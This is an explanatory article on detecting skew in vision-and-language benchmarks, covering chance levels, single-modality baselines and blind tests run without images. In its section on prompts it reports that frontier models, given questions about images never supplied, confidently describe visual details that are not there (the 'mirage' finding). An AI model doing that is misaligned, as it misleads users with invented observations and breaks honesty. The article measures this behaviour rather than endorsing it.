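# Checking vision-and-language benchmarks for skew with single-modality baselines and human performance

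## What a skewed vision-and-language dataset is

A vision-and-language benchmark is a fixed set of test items that pair an image or video with text. Researchers use it to measure how well an AI model handles the two together. The most common form is visual question answering, where each item has an image, a question about it and a reference answer. Many benchmarks also give a short list of answer options, with one right answer and several wrong ones called distractors or decoys. A program compares the model's answer with the reference, and the model's score is the average over all items.

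Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) set the pattern for later datasets with *VQA*. They showed crowd workers everyday photographs and asked them to write questions that would stump a "smart robot" but that anyone looking at the picture could answer. Three workers each wrote a question for every photograph, which gave about 614,000 questions on some 205,000 images, including "How many slices of pizza are there?" and "What is the mustache made of?". Ten other workers then answered each question. A model's answer earns full credit if at least three of the ten gave the same answer, and partial credit if one or two did.

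Developers commonly read a high score on a vision-and-language benchmark as evidence that a model understands images. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, describe this as the field's standing assumption and note that some developers have used such scores to claim that models surpass human experts. The inference is sound only if the questions can't be answered without the images, and often they can be. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, gave five current models the questions from AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams, without the diagrams, and the models still answered 66.7% correctly.

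A vision-and-language dataset is skewed when some regularity in it makes the answer predictable from one input alone. In most known cases that input is the question, though it can also be the image. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, collected the best-known examples from the 2015 VQA dataset. "Tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" is right for 39% of those that begin "How many". For questions that begin "Do you see a", a program that always answers "yes", ignoring the image and the rest of the question, scores 87%. VQA's lenient scoring rule inflates that last figure somewhat. Agrawal and colleagues found that "yes" makes up 58.83% of the answers to yes/no questions, but always answering "yes" scores 70.81% on them.

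### Why equal answer frequencies are not enough

Making every answer equally common across a dataset does not fix the skew, because a model can still guess from the wording of the question. In VQA, the answer to questions that start "Is there a clock" is "yes" 98% of the time, and the answer to questions that start "Is the man standing" is "no" 69% of the time. Suppose a test had 28% clock questions and 72% standing questions. "Yes" and "no" would each be right about half the time, so a model that ignored both the question and the image would score about 50%. A model that read the first few words and gave the usual answer would score 0.28 × 98 + 0.72 × 69, or about 77%, without seeing the image.

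Let P(a) be the share of items whose answer is a, and P(a|q) that share among questions of kind q. The best guesser that ignores the question scores max P(a). The best guesser that knows only the question's kind scores the sum over q of P(q) × max P(a|q), which is never lower and can be much higher. Goyal and colleagues therefore argue that a dataset needs high entropy (a wide spread of answers) in P(A|Q), and that making P(A) uniform achieves little. They built the second version of VQA on that principle.

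*Yin and Yang* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015) found that answering "yes" to every yes/no question about a set of clipart scenes scored 68.67%. A program that memorised the most common answer for each opening of up to four words scored 75.11%, and a neural network given the whole question but not the scene scored 78.90%. Two models that were also given the scene scored 78.49% and 79.20%. Seeing the scene therefore improved accuracy by at most 0.30 percentage points over the question-only network, which a reader could not have known from the last two scores alone.

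### Where skew comes from

Much of the skew comes from the people who write the questions. People who look at a photograph as they write tend to ask about what is there, so they ask "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" almost only when there is one. Researchers call this visual priming bias. It can also make "no" the more common answer. In the clipart data, the answer to questions beginning "Are there leaves on" was "no" 98% of the time (on only 22 questions), since people think to ask about leaves when a tree is bare. *Visual Dialog* (2016) describes a dataset that avoids this bias because its questioners never saw the image.

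However, hiding the image from annotators can also cause problems when they write the wrong options. *Being Negative but Constructively* (Chao, Hu and Sha, 2017) examined Visual7W, a multiple-choice dataset whose annotators wrote plausible wrong answers after seeing only the question and the right answer. If the question was "What animal is running?" and the right answer was "dog", they might write "tiger", "lion" and "cat". A model could then choose "dog" from the photograph and the options, without the question.

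Question templates are a second large source of skew. Many recent benchmarks generate their questions automatically by filling slots in fixed sentences from a database of scenes, so any imbalance in the database passes into the answers. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that "2" is the answer to more than half the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions about videos. In CV-Bench, where some questions ask which of two objects is nearer, books are the nearer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while a bookcase is the nearer object in none of the 42 that mention one. Filtering does not always catch this. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) examined a task in *Shifting the Baseline* in which an agent moves through a simulated house to answer questions, and found that half of the answers to "What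 color is the bathtub?" were grey, even though the task's designers had already removed questions with too predictable an answer.

The world has regularities, and a representative sample of photographs will show them. Bananas are mostly yellow, and fire hydrants in American photographs are mostly red. When Goyal and colleagues asked workers to find a similar picture with a banana of another colour, the workers often could not. These regularities are not annotator errors, and a dataset designer can remove them only by making the sample less representative.

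Distractors written by language models are a newer source of skew. *SUREON* (Perez, Rau and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a benchmark of questions about surgical videos, describes two faults in them. The wrong options differ from the right one in length, specificity, clinical detail and phrasing, so one option looks correct from its wording alone. Distractors from a single model also share patterns of syntax and vocabulary that another model can learn to detect. Perez and colleagues report that mixing distractors from three models reduced shortcut learning, but it may not remove all the patterns. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports an experiment on sentence pairs, without images, in which classifiers trained on one language model's text transferred well to text from other language models and poorly to text by people. If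 the same is true of distractors, language models share some of these patterns.

Skew can also enter through the image, typically when designers edit pictures to create a new class of item. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examines benchmarks that test whether a model recognises an unanswerable question. In one subset, the designers made items unanswerable by masking parts of the image, and the masks left visible traces. A simple classifier given only the images separated answerable from unanswerable items perfectly. In two subsets of another benchmark, the question text alone revealed which items were unanswerable.

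### Knowledge-based and statistical shortcuts

The remaining source lies outside the dataset, in what a language model learned during pretraining. Brown and colleagues define a non-visual shortcut as any pattern that makes the image unnecessary in a task meant to measure visual understanding, and they divide these shortcuts into two kinds. A knowledge-based shortcut comes from pretraining. For example, a model can answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" from the usual height of refrigerators. A statistical shortcut comes from regularities in the benchmark's own questions and answers, such as the many "2"s in VSI-Bench, and a model can learn it only from the benchmark or from data made the same way.

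Tests without visual input can help tell the two apart. Brown and colleagues trained a text-only model on part of each benchmark's test questions and scored it on the rest. On VSI-Bench, the training raised its score by 17.9 points. On MMMU, a benchmark of expert-knowledge questions, it changed the score by −0.7 or +5.4 points depending on the measure, so there was little to learn from the questions. Yet GPT-4o, with no special training, correctly answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images. Without visual input, larger language models also did better than smaller ones on MMMU, but not on VSI-Bench.

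It is debatable whether a knowledge-based shortcut is a fault. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) allowed that background knowledge of the world may be a fair part of understanding language, and objected more to learned statistical accidents, but they were writing about purely textual datasets. The argument is weaker for a benchmark that is supposed to test vision, since a model that knows how tall refrigerators usually are can answer a question about one's height without looking at the image. Background knowledge and learned statistics are also sometimes hard to tell apart. A model may know that bananas are yellow from pretraining or learn it from a few thousand VQA questions, and its answer is the same either way.

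The two kinds of shortcut need different detection methods. A careful reader can often spot a knowledge-based shortcut in a single item, but a statistical one appears only across many items. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) points out that people miss these patterns because they reason about examples one at a time. For example, a question whose answer is "2" has nothing wrong with it on its own, even if "2" is the answer too often across the dataset.

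### How the check reached this field

The standard way to expose such patterns is to withhold part of the input and measure how well a model still does. The best-known example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) makes a second sentence (the hypothesis) true, false or neither. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that a simple text classifier given only the hypotheses, which should not be enough to determine the label, correctly labelled 67% of SNLI, a large dataset of this kind. Always choosing the most common label scored 34.3%. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had fallen into habits, such as using "no" or "nobody" to produce a contradiction. In the same year, Poliak and colleagues ran a similar test on ten datasets, beat the most-common-label baseline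 on six, and urged that every future dataset report include the test.

The idea also has roots in vision-and-language research. Agrawal and colleagues published question-only and image-only scores for VQA in 2015, and Gururangan and colleagues cite later work on VQA's biases among their precedents. The language work added a general argument and a habit of reporting such scores. Thomason and colleagues brought both back to tasks with images, citing the two literatures together. Many papers had withheld only the language or only the vision, so they also recommended testing with each withheld in turn.

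### The five scores

A designer who follows that advice gets five numbers. The table lists them for two early datasets, the open-ended version of VQA and Visual7W with four answer options.

| Score | Question it answers | VQA (Agrawal and colleagues) | Visual7W (Chao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | What does a guesser earn who uses neither the image nor the wording of the question? | 29.66 (always "yes") | 25.0 |
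| Language-only baseline | How much can a model answer from the text, without the image? | 50.39 | 58.2 |
| Vision-only baseline | How much can a model answer from the image, without the question? | 28.13 | 62.4 |
| Full-input model | How much does a model answer with everything, and how much does that add? | 57.75 | 65.7 |
| Human baseline | Can people answer the items, and how much room is left above the model? | 83.30 | 88.4 |

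All figures are percentages. The human scores come from a different test split in VQA and from a sample of 1,000 items in Visual7W, so small differences between human and model scores mean little. VQA is skewed toward language. A model given only the question scored within about seven points of the full-input model, while a model given only the image did worse than always answering "yes". Visual7W is skewed toward the image. Its image-and-options model came within 3.3 points of the full-input model, as one would expect when annotators wrote the distractors without seeing the picture. In both datasets people scored more than 20 points above the best model in the table, so the items were answerable and the models had much room to improve.

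In multiple-choice benchmarks, the answer options are also an input, and both single-modality baselines in the Visual7W column received them. Some recent audits therefore also test the options alone. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) scores every item with all the inputs, with the image and options, with the question and options, and with the options alone. On Visual7W, Chao and colleagues found that a model trained on the options alone picked the right one 52.9% of the time, more than double the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

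## Setting the chance level

A score of 45% is poor if a guesser would get 42% and respectable if a guesser would get 5%, so a designer has to set the chance level before interpreting any other baseline. From roughly weakest to strongest, a guesser can pick at random among the options, always give the most common answer in the dataset, or give the most common answer to each kind of question. The chance level can also come from a real model that receives the image and the question of other items.

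### Picking at random among the options

If item i has K_i options, a random pick is right with probability 1/K_i. Over N items the expected score is

chance = (1/N) × Σ 1/K_i

When items have different numbers of options, chance is the average of one divided by each item's number of options. If half the items have two options and half have four, chance is (50 + 25)/2, or 37.5%. Dividing one by the average number of options, three, would wrongly give 33.3%. Brown and colleagues report a chance level of 41.8% for CV-Bench, calculated this way. IQUAD V1, a set of questions about simulated rooms, has three question types. Two are yes/no questions (whether an object is present, and whether one object is inside another), and the third asks for a count from 0 to 3. Chance is therefore 50%, 50% and 25%, and Thomason and colleagues used the average, 41.7%, as their baseline.

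The chance level must weight items the same way the model's score does. *SPACENUM* (2026), a benchmark on spatial numbers, averages over 20 subtasks, 16 with a chance level of 25% and four with 50%, so its random guesser scores 30.0%. The choice of weights affects the score. The twelve volunteers who answered *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026) scored 87.2% when its 16 task types counted equally, but 86.5% when every question counted equally (3,340 of 3,862 correct).

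Repeating questions also changes how much each one counts. *SAVU-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of sound and video, asks each question once for every rotation of its options and pools all the replies, so a four-option question counts four times and a two-option question twice. A random guesser gets one right reply per question on average, however many options it has, so chance becomes N / Σ K_i, or one divided by the average number of options. Under this protocol, the half-and-half dataset above has a chance level of 33.3%, although its questions are the same. *SAVU-Bench* computes chance this way and gets 42.2% for a reasoning task with mixed option counts, on which the best of its twelve models scored 45.8%.

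To compare benchmarks with different option counts, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) rescaled every multiple-choice score in *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* as (score − chance) / (100 − chance). Random choice becomes 0 and a perfect score stays 100. A raw 70% becomes 60 with four options and 40 with two. The rescaling corrects only for uniform guessing, so if some answers are correct more often than others, a model can still gain by favoring them.

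### Giving the usual answer

A more extreme version of the earlier clock-and-standing example shows how much the choice of guesser can matter. This invented dataset has 1,000 yes/no questions. Half begin "Is there a clock", and the answer to 450 of those 500 is "yes". The other half begin "Is the man standing", and the answer to 450 of those is "no". Overall, each answer is correct for 500 questions.

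| Guesser | Clock questions | Standing questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Most common answer overall (a tie, here "yes") | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Most common answer per question type | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Question-reading model given other items' images and questions | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose a full-input model scores 92% on this dataset. It beats the majority guesser by 42 points but beats a program that reads only the first few words of the question by just two, so most of the 42-point gain may not come from looking at the images.

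Thomason and colleagues argued that random and majority baselines are too weak, because a baseline should capture the regularities in a dataset, and beating it should mean that a model is solving the task. On real datasets, models given only text often score well above these baselines. On EQA, always giving the most common answer scored 19.8%, while a model trained on the questions alone scored 48.8%. On the original VQA data, a question-only model beat the most common answer by about 21 points. *Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests models that explore scanned rooms, reports 28.0% for random guessing on the answerable questions and up to 44.2% for models without any images.

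The argument works less well against the per-type guesser, which finds the whole skew in the invented dataset without a neural network. But someone has to define the types. If a designer files both kinds of question under "yes/no", the per-type guesser scores only 50%, while a model that reads the questions still scores 90%. On the clipart questions described earlier, the program that memorised an answer for each question opening likewise scored a few points below the network that read the whole question.

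Very fine types cause the opposite error. If each type has only two yes/no questions and the answers are coin flips, the more common answer within a type is right 75% of the time on average, because the two answers match in about half the types. A designer can avoid this by finding each type's most common answer on one set of questions and scoring the guesser on another.

A model without images is not always a stronger baseline than a simple guesser. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), who introduced VSI-Bench in *Thinking in Space*, found that strong models without the video generally did worse than a guesser that gives the most common answer for each task. On IQUAD V1, a model trained on the questions alone scored 41.7%, exactly chance. The random baseline was good enough there, but nobody could have known that without training the model. The safest course is to report both a per-type guesser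 and a language-only model, and to compare the full-input model with whichever scores higher.

When the number of options varies between questions, always giving the same answer can score lower than guessing at random. On IQUAD V1, always answering "yes" would be right on half of the questions in the two yes/no types and none of the counting questions, which gives 33.3% if the three types count equally. Picking at random among each question's valid answers would score higher.

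Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, ran the fourth guesser on 23 multiple-choice benchmarks. They replaced both the image and the question of each item with those of randomly chosen items, and scored the model's reply against the original item's answer. They preferred this to a blank image or an empty question because blanks are unlike normal input and can make a model behave unpredictably. The swap breaks the link between the question and the answer, which is why this guesser scores only 50% on the invented dataset. It keeps the model's own habits, though, such as a tendency to pick one answer letter or the longest option. Its score is therefore a chance level for that particular model and a poor test for skew. Madaan and colleagues also recommend repeating the test within subgroups, such as question types, where skew can go unnoticed.

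### Items scored in groups

Some benchmarks give credit only if a model gets several linked judgements right. The best-known is *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022). Each of its 400 examples has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The model scores how well each image matches each caption, giving scores a and d for the two correct pairs and b and c for the two wrong pairs.

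- The text score is 1 if the model prefers the right caption for both images, that is, if a > b and d > c. Each comparison is a coin flip for a guesser, so chance is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
- The image score is 1 if the model prefers the right image for both captions, that is, if a > c and d > b. Chance is again 1/4.
- The group score is 1 if all four comparisons are right. Both a and d must then be higher than both b and c, so the correct pairs must take the top two places among the four scores. There are six equally likely ways to fill those places, and only one is right, so chance is 1/6.

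Multiplying 1/4 by 1/4 to get 1/16 is wrong here because the comparisons share the same four numbers. It would be right if a model answered four separate two-way questions and a guesser flipped a fresh coin for each. The chance level therefore depends on how the evaluation collects the answers as well as on the items. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) gives the same three chance levels but swaps the names "text score" and "image score".

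Models can score below chance on items like these. All 19 model versions that Thrush and colleagues tested scored below 25% on the image score and below 16.67% on the group score. A consistent bias produces such results. A model that prefers the same caption whatever the image is right for one image and wrong for the other, so its text score is 0%. Thrush and colleagues suspected this bias in the models that scored 0% on pairs of images from the same photo series. For the same reason, a language-only model would score 0% on Winoground, not 25%.

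### Numbers and free text

A random pick needs a list of options, which many questions lack. Some VSI-Bench tasks ask for a room's area or the distance between two objects, and Yang and colleagues considered random chance inapplicable to them. They scored these answers by mean relative accuracy, which sets ten limits on the relative error, from 50% down to 5%, and gives 0.1 points for each limit the error is below. If a room has three chairs and the model answers two, the error is 33%, which is below the 50%, 45%, 40% and 35% limits, so the answer earns 0.4.

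The benchmark's chance baseline gives the most frequent answer for each task instead of a random one, and it averages 34.0% across the benchmark. GPT-4o also averaged 34.0% with the video, and seven of the twelve open-source models scored below the baseline. Partial credit raises the baseline's score. For example, answering "2" to every counting question earns full marks on the many questions whose answer is two, and 0.4 on each question whose answer is three.

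However, the most frequent answer may not be the best constant guess. Measured distances rarely repeat exactly, so the most frequent value can be nearly arbitrary. Relative error is also larger for overestimates than for underestimates by the same factor: guessing 4 metres when the truth is 2 gives an error of 100%, while guessing 2 when the truth is 4 gives 50%. A designer can find the strongest constant guess by trying a range of values and keeping the one that scores best under the benchmark's own metric.

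For distances, Liu and colleagues instead drew guesses uniformly from the range of possible answers, which scored 17.0%. This restores a defined chance level, but the level depends on the range. A wide range produces many absurd guesses and a low chance level, which makes every model look better.

Random guessing is close to useless as a baseline for free-text answers. The VQA models that Goyal and colleagues tested chose among the 1,000 or 3,000 most common answers, and a random pick from such a list would almost never be right. Always answering "yes" scored more than 25%, so the weakest baseline worth reporting is one that always gives the most common answer.

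### Answer letters and unreadable replies

In a multiple-choice benchmark, a model may be able to exploit the position of the right answer. If the right answer is option C in 35 of 100 four-option items, always replying "C" scores 35%, although the formula gives 25%. Yang and colleagues spread the right answers in VSI-Bench as evenly as possible over the letters. This stops a model from beating chance by always giving the same letter, but a model that favours one letter can still gain on some items and lose on others.

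Rotating the options corrects for a model's preference for a particular letter, but not for its preference for particular wording. A model that always replies "C" gets exactly one rotation of each question right, so it scores exactly chance under Chen and colleagues' pooled scoring. A stricter rule gives credit only if the model is right in every rotation. Under that rule, picking at random each time succeeds on a four-option question with probability (1/4)^4, or 0.4%. But a model that always prefers the same option for its wording, wherever it appears, would still be right about a quarter of the time if the wording is unrelated to the answer. Cai and colleagues found that a single ordering ranked models much as rotation did, with a fraction of the computation, and they mostly used one ordering.

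Models also sometimes refuse to answer, or reply in a form from which the scoring program can't extract an option. Cai and colleagues count a reply as wrong if two rounds of extraction rules fail, and their prompt tells models never to refuse. Under this rule, a model that gives unreadable replies to a fifth of four-option questions and guesses on the rest scores 20%, which looks worse than the 25% expected by chance. The alternative is to give each unreadable reply a random option. Brown and colleagues compared the two rules on CV-Bench, where a text-only model's measured gain from training was 13.1 points with random options and 18.4 with unreadable replies marked wrong. Much of the extra gain came from learning the answer format. They reported the smaller figure. Under either rule, the share of unreadable replies is worth reporting with the score.

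The chance level also needs to account for unanswerable questions. A guesser that always picks an answer scores zero on these, so the random baseline of Liu and colleagues falls from 28.0% on answerable questions to 26.2% on all questions.

### Telling a score from chance

A random guesser's score varies around its expected value. For N independent items with the same chance level p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). With 1,000 four-option items, that is √(0.25 × 0.75/1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points, so 95% of random guessers would score between roughly 22.3% and 27.7%. A model that scores 26% on such a benchmark may therefore be doing no better than guessing.

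Scores on small subsets are much noisier. Chen and colleagues drew 30 questions per task to compare models with people. In two of the tasks, where models chose a match from three candidates, four models scored between 20.00% and 43.33%. Chance was 33.3% with a standard error of 8.6 points, so none of those scores is clearly different from guessing.

Testing more models makes it more likely that at least one scores well by luck. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) calculated this effect for the Winograd Schema Challenge, a text-only set of 273 two-option puzzles about pronouns. A single random guesser has a 4% probability of scoring above 55%, but the probability that at least one of ten does is 37%. A common remedy is to divide the accepted error rate by the number of models. With 1,000 four-option items and a 5% error rate, a model tested alone must score above about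 27.3% to beat chance, while each of twenty models must score above about 28.8%.

The method of estimating the interval matters too. Thrush and colleagues split Winoground into four groups of 100 examples and computed each model's interval from its four group scores. UNITER (base) and FLAVA (ITM) had the same text score of 32.25%, but UNITER's interval was 25.84% to 38.66%, just above chance, and FLAVA's was 20.04% to 44.46%, which includes chance. Four numbers are too few to estimate a spread reliably. The formula above, applied to all 400 examples, gives both models an interval of about 27.7% to 36.8%, which is above chance.

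This assumes that the items are independent, but items that share an image are not. A model that misreads a photograph is likely to get several questions about it wrong. If each image has m questions and the correlation between a model's results on two of them is r, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r). VQA has three questions per image, so a correlation of 0.1 adds about 10%. VSI-Bench has 5,130 questions on 288 videos, or about 18 per video, so the same correlation adds about 64%. A random guesser's results have no such correlation, so only the interval around the model's score needs widening. Designers can estimate that interval without knowing r by resampling whole images, with all their questions, and recomputing the score each time. The same applies when a question is repeated with its options rotated, since four replies to one question are much weaker evidence than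 replies to four different questions.

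## Testing a pretrained model without the image

A blind test can reveal skew that a guesser giving the usual answer misses because its designer did not think to look for it. The designer gives a pretrained model the benchmark's questions without the images and counts how many it still gets right. The test needs no training and takes about as much compute as an ordinary evaluation. The vision-blind gap is the model's score with the images minus its score without them.

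Question-only scores date back to VQA, but two papers from 2024 helped make the test common for pretrained models. The MMStar paper used it to discard questions that models could answer from the text. The Cambrian-1 paper, which introduces a family of open vision-language models, compared benchmark scores with vision enabled and disabled. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark, describes the basic protocol, which removes the image and keeps the prompt and scoring rules the same. The designer still has to choose the models, how to remove the image, the wording of the prompt, the number of replies per question and how to treat refusals, and each choice can change the score.

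### Choosing the models

A blind score depends on the model as well as the benchmark. A weak model may miss a clue in the wording that a stronger one would use, so a low score from one small model provides little evidence about the questions. Yuan and colleagues used five models from different companies. Madaan and colleagues took a majority vote of three models to reduce the influence of any single model.

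A plain language model is worth testing too, because a vision-language model can do worse on text alone than the language model it is built on. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared such a pair on MMLU and ARC, two sets of exam questions without pictures. The language model Vicuna-1.5-7B answered 53.9% correctly, but LLaVA-1.5-7B, which adds vision to that same model, answered only 39.8%. A blind test that used only LLaVA could therefore miss many questions that can be answered from the text alone. Both models are small and old by now, and the loss may be smaller in current ones.

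The runs with and without images should use the same model version and settings, which is hard when a company hosts the model. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored 20 models with and without images, but Google withdrew their access to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite before the second run. They used Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead, so the vision-blind gap in that case is the difference between two different models' scores. Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort with images and at medium effort without them, because high effort sometimes produced endless replies. They saw no significant difference between the two settings on the datasets they checked.

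### Removing the image

A designer can send only the text, or replace the image with a blank picture, random noise, or an image from another item. Some models can't run without a picture. Of the 20 models that Kang and colleagues tested, 12 accepted text alone, and the other eight received a plain grey picture the same size as the original.

Madaan and colleagues avoid blank images because such unnatural inputs can make a model behave unpredictably. *TokenSwap* (2026) reports that adding pure-white images to questions that were already complete in text changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. This suggests that the disruption is small, but those questions did not need an image. When a question is about the image, a blank also supplies an answer. A model that answers accurately about a black image will say "no" to "Is there a dog?", so its blind score depends partly on how many of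 the benchmark's answers are "no".

Leaving the image out can also give a model an unfamiliar kind of input, which may account for some of the loss in a text-only run. On questions from the original VQA dataset, LLaVA scored 88.3% with the photograph and 72.3% when Kim and colleagues replaced the photograph with a written description. When they replaced the description with a picture generated from it, the score rose to 84.4%, although the new picture could hold no more information about the photograph than the description did. LLaVA evidently handles a picture better than text that describes one.

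Swapping in another item's image avoids both problems but can understate how much the text reveals about the answer. A model asked "What colour is the banana?" without an image would probably answer "yellow" and be right, but it may answer "green" if shown a photograph of a green apple. This error is largest for models that rely on images. The swap can also overstate how much the text reveals if the new image happens to fit the question. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, audited 3,000 questions that they had paired with a wrong image from the same field, such as another chest X-ray. They found only two pairs in which the image plausibly showed what the question asked about. Accidental matches should be much more common for yes/no questions about everyday photographs.

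*To See or To Please* (2026) avoids such matches by choosing an image that contains none of the objects in the question, so the correct answer to every question about whether an object is present becomes "no". Its main condition is a black picture, and it repeats its measurements with Gaussian noise as a check.

*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) collects a model's replies to a black picture, a white picture, noise and no image, and takes the most common reply. This makes the result depend less on any one method, but hides disagreement between methods that a designer would want to know about. Broad comparisons seem to hold across methods, though exact scores are less likely to agree. *ASTERISM* (2026), a benchmark of questions about several images, compared the items its designers kept with those they removed because one image was enough to answer them.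 All 23 models recovered more of their full score from a single image on the removed items than on the kept ones, whether the other images were grey or came from other items. A reasonable default is to leave the image out wherever the model allows it, repeat the test with swapped images, and report both scores.

### What the prompt says about the image

Ordinary evaluation prompts are written for questions that come with an image. For MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscopy questions, Asadi and colleagues told models to answer "based on the microscopy image" and select exactly one option. They kept this prompt for the blind test and left out the images.

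The same group, based at Stanford University, wrote 200 questions about images that they never supplied. The frontier models they tested described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models described details this way 90% to 100% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage, and they say that a model that does this is in mirage mode.

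Many designers instead tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. In March 2026, Asadi and colleagues compared this guess prompt with the unchanged prompt by testing OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM (expert medical questions with clinical images) and MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU. With the unchanged prompt, the model answered 456 of 1,042 questions correctly on MicroVQA, 877 of 2,000 on MedXpertQA-MM and 829 of 1,730 on MMMU-Pro. Its accuracy was lower on all three with the guess prompt. On MMMU-Pro, it did better with the unchanged prompt in 23 of 30 subjects, better with the guess prompt in five, and equally well with both in two.

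This is a problem for benchmarks whose designers relied on a guess prompt to find questions that don't need the image. MicroVQA's designers used this method to remove language shortcuts, yet GPT-5.1 still answered 43.8% of the questions correctly without images, about twice the chance level. A question can pass the guess test and still be answerable without the image in the actual evaluation. Some of MicroVQA's remaining weakness may also arise because GPT-5.1 is probably stronger than the models its designers used as a filter.

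Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model works in two different ways. When it knows that the image is missing, it reasons cautiously from what the question says. When it assumes an image is there, it also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. They say themselves that this account of the mechanism is an inference. The experiment can't settle the matter, because the guess prompt changed several things at once:

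- It said that the image was missing.
- It told the model to take its best guess from its knowledge.
- It asked for a written reason for the answer.
- It contradicted the earlier part of the prompt, which still told the model to use the image.

Any of these could lower the score. A model asked for a reason may choose the option that is easiest to justify, and a model told to guess may put less effort into the question. If the model has memorised some test items, an ordinary evaluation prompt may also be closer to their form in the training data. A better experiment would add these changes one at a time, starting by adding only the request for a reason to the original prompt. It would also repeat each run, since the standard error of a single score on MicroVQA is about 1.5 points.

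Until someone runs that experiment, the unchanged prompt is the better choice for the main blind score. It differs from the full evaluation only in the missing image, so the vision-blind gap shows the effect of removing the image. A guess prompt is a useful second measurement, especially for models that refuse to answer the unchanged prompt. If the two scores differ, the higher one is the better estimate of how well the questions can be answered from the text alone.

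### Repeated replies, refusals and categories

One reply per question is enough to estimate average accuracy over a thousand questions, but not to judge any single question, which a model may get right by luck. Yuan and colleagues therefore collected eight replies to each question from each of their five models, 40 in all. If all 40 were independent random guesses, more than half would be right on only about 0.02% of four-option questions.

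Replies from the same model are not fully independent. A model that prefers the longest option will choose it in all eight replies, so adding models is more useful than collecting more replies from one model. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) handles lucky matches differently, by degrading the image gradually and counting an answer as independent of the image only if it stays the same at every step.

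Repeating the same questions also can't make up for having too few of them. Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, put 60 questions from an Italian medical exam to each of four models ten times, with the real images and with blank placeholders. Their confidence intervals still extend about 10 points either side of most scores, because there are only 60 questions.

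Refusals also affected their results. GPT-4o fell from 83.2% to 55.3% without the images, while the other three models lost between 2.4 and 8.5 points. GPT-4o lost so much largely because it refused to answer when it had no image. Its score without images is therefore a poor measure of how well it could have guessed, and the larger drop doesn't mean that it used the images much more.

Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 four-option questions and gets 36 of the other 60 right. Its blind score is 36% if refusals count as wrong, 46% if each refusal gets a quarter point, the average for a random guess, and 60% on the questions it answered. The last figure is probably too high, since a model is likely to answer the questions that are easiest for it to guess. The refusal rate should be reported with the score, as with unreadable replies.

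Refusals can be uncommon. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of scientific questions, gave 28 models 1,116 questions without the images, and only 9.2% of the replies mentioned that an image was missing.

Empty replies should be counted separately. Ahmed and colleagues put 4,751 questions from ten benchmarks to five models, with and without images. GPT-5.5 gave empty replies to 78.9% of the questions without images and 38.4% with them. The researchers limited most replies to 128 tokens (short pieces of words), which cut off long answers. This probably explains why the five models averaged only 6% on MMMU-Pro without images and 10% with them, when random guessing would score about 25% and GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images in the Stanford experiment. When a score with images is far below chance, the scoring has probably failed, and the corresponding score without images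 is uninformative.

Blind scores also need to be broken down by category, as Madaan and colleagues recommend. On ADE and COCO, two benchmarks built from everyday photographs, they found that models with swapped images did little better than chance overall but did well on questions about the relative location of objects. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, text alone accounted for most of the accuracy on questions for grades 10 to 12.

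It also helps to keep the model's replies to each question both with and without the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares the two because you can't tell from a single reply whether the model used the image.

### Blind scores in 2026

The 66.7% on AI2D was the highest blind score among the 18 benchmarks that Yuan and colleagues checked. The score on MMMU, which has university-level questions, was 51.2%. They limited the models' average accuracy without images to 80% on yes/no questions and 50% on the rest, which disqualified 40.7% of the 23,250 questions across all 18 benchmarks. The models were small and cheap, such as GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger models might well do better.

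*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) is at the other extreme. It uses 540 images from 21 public benchmarks, each with its original question and four new ones written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the new questions build on the original question or on smaller questions about the image, and the fourth is based on the image alone. Without the images, six open-weight models answered between 1% and 9% of the questions correctly. With the images, they answered 40% to 69% of the original questions correctly.

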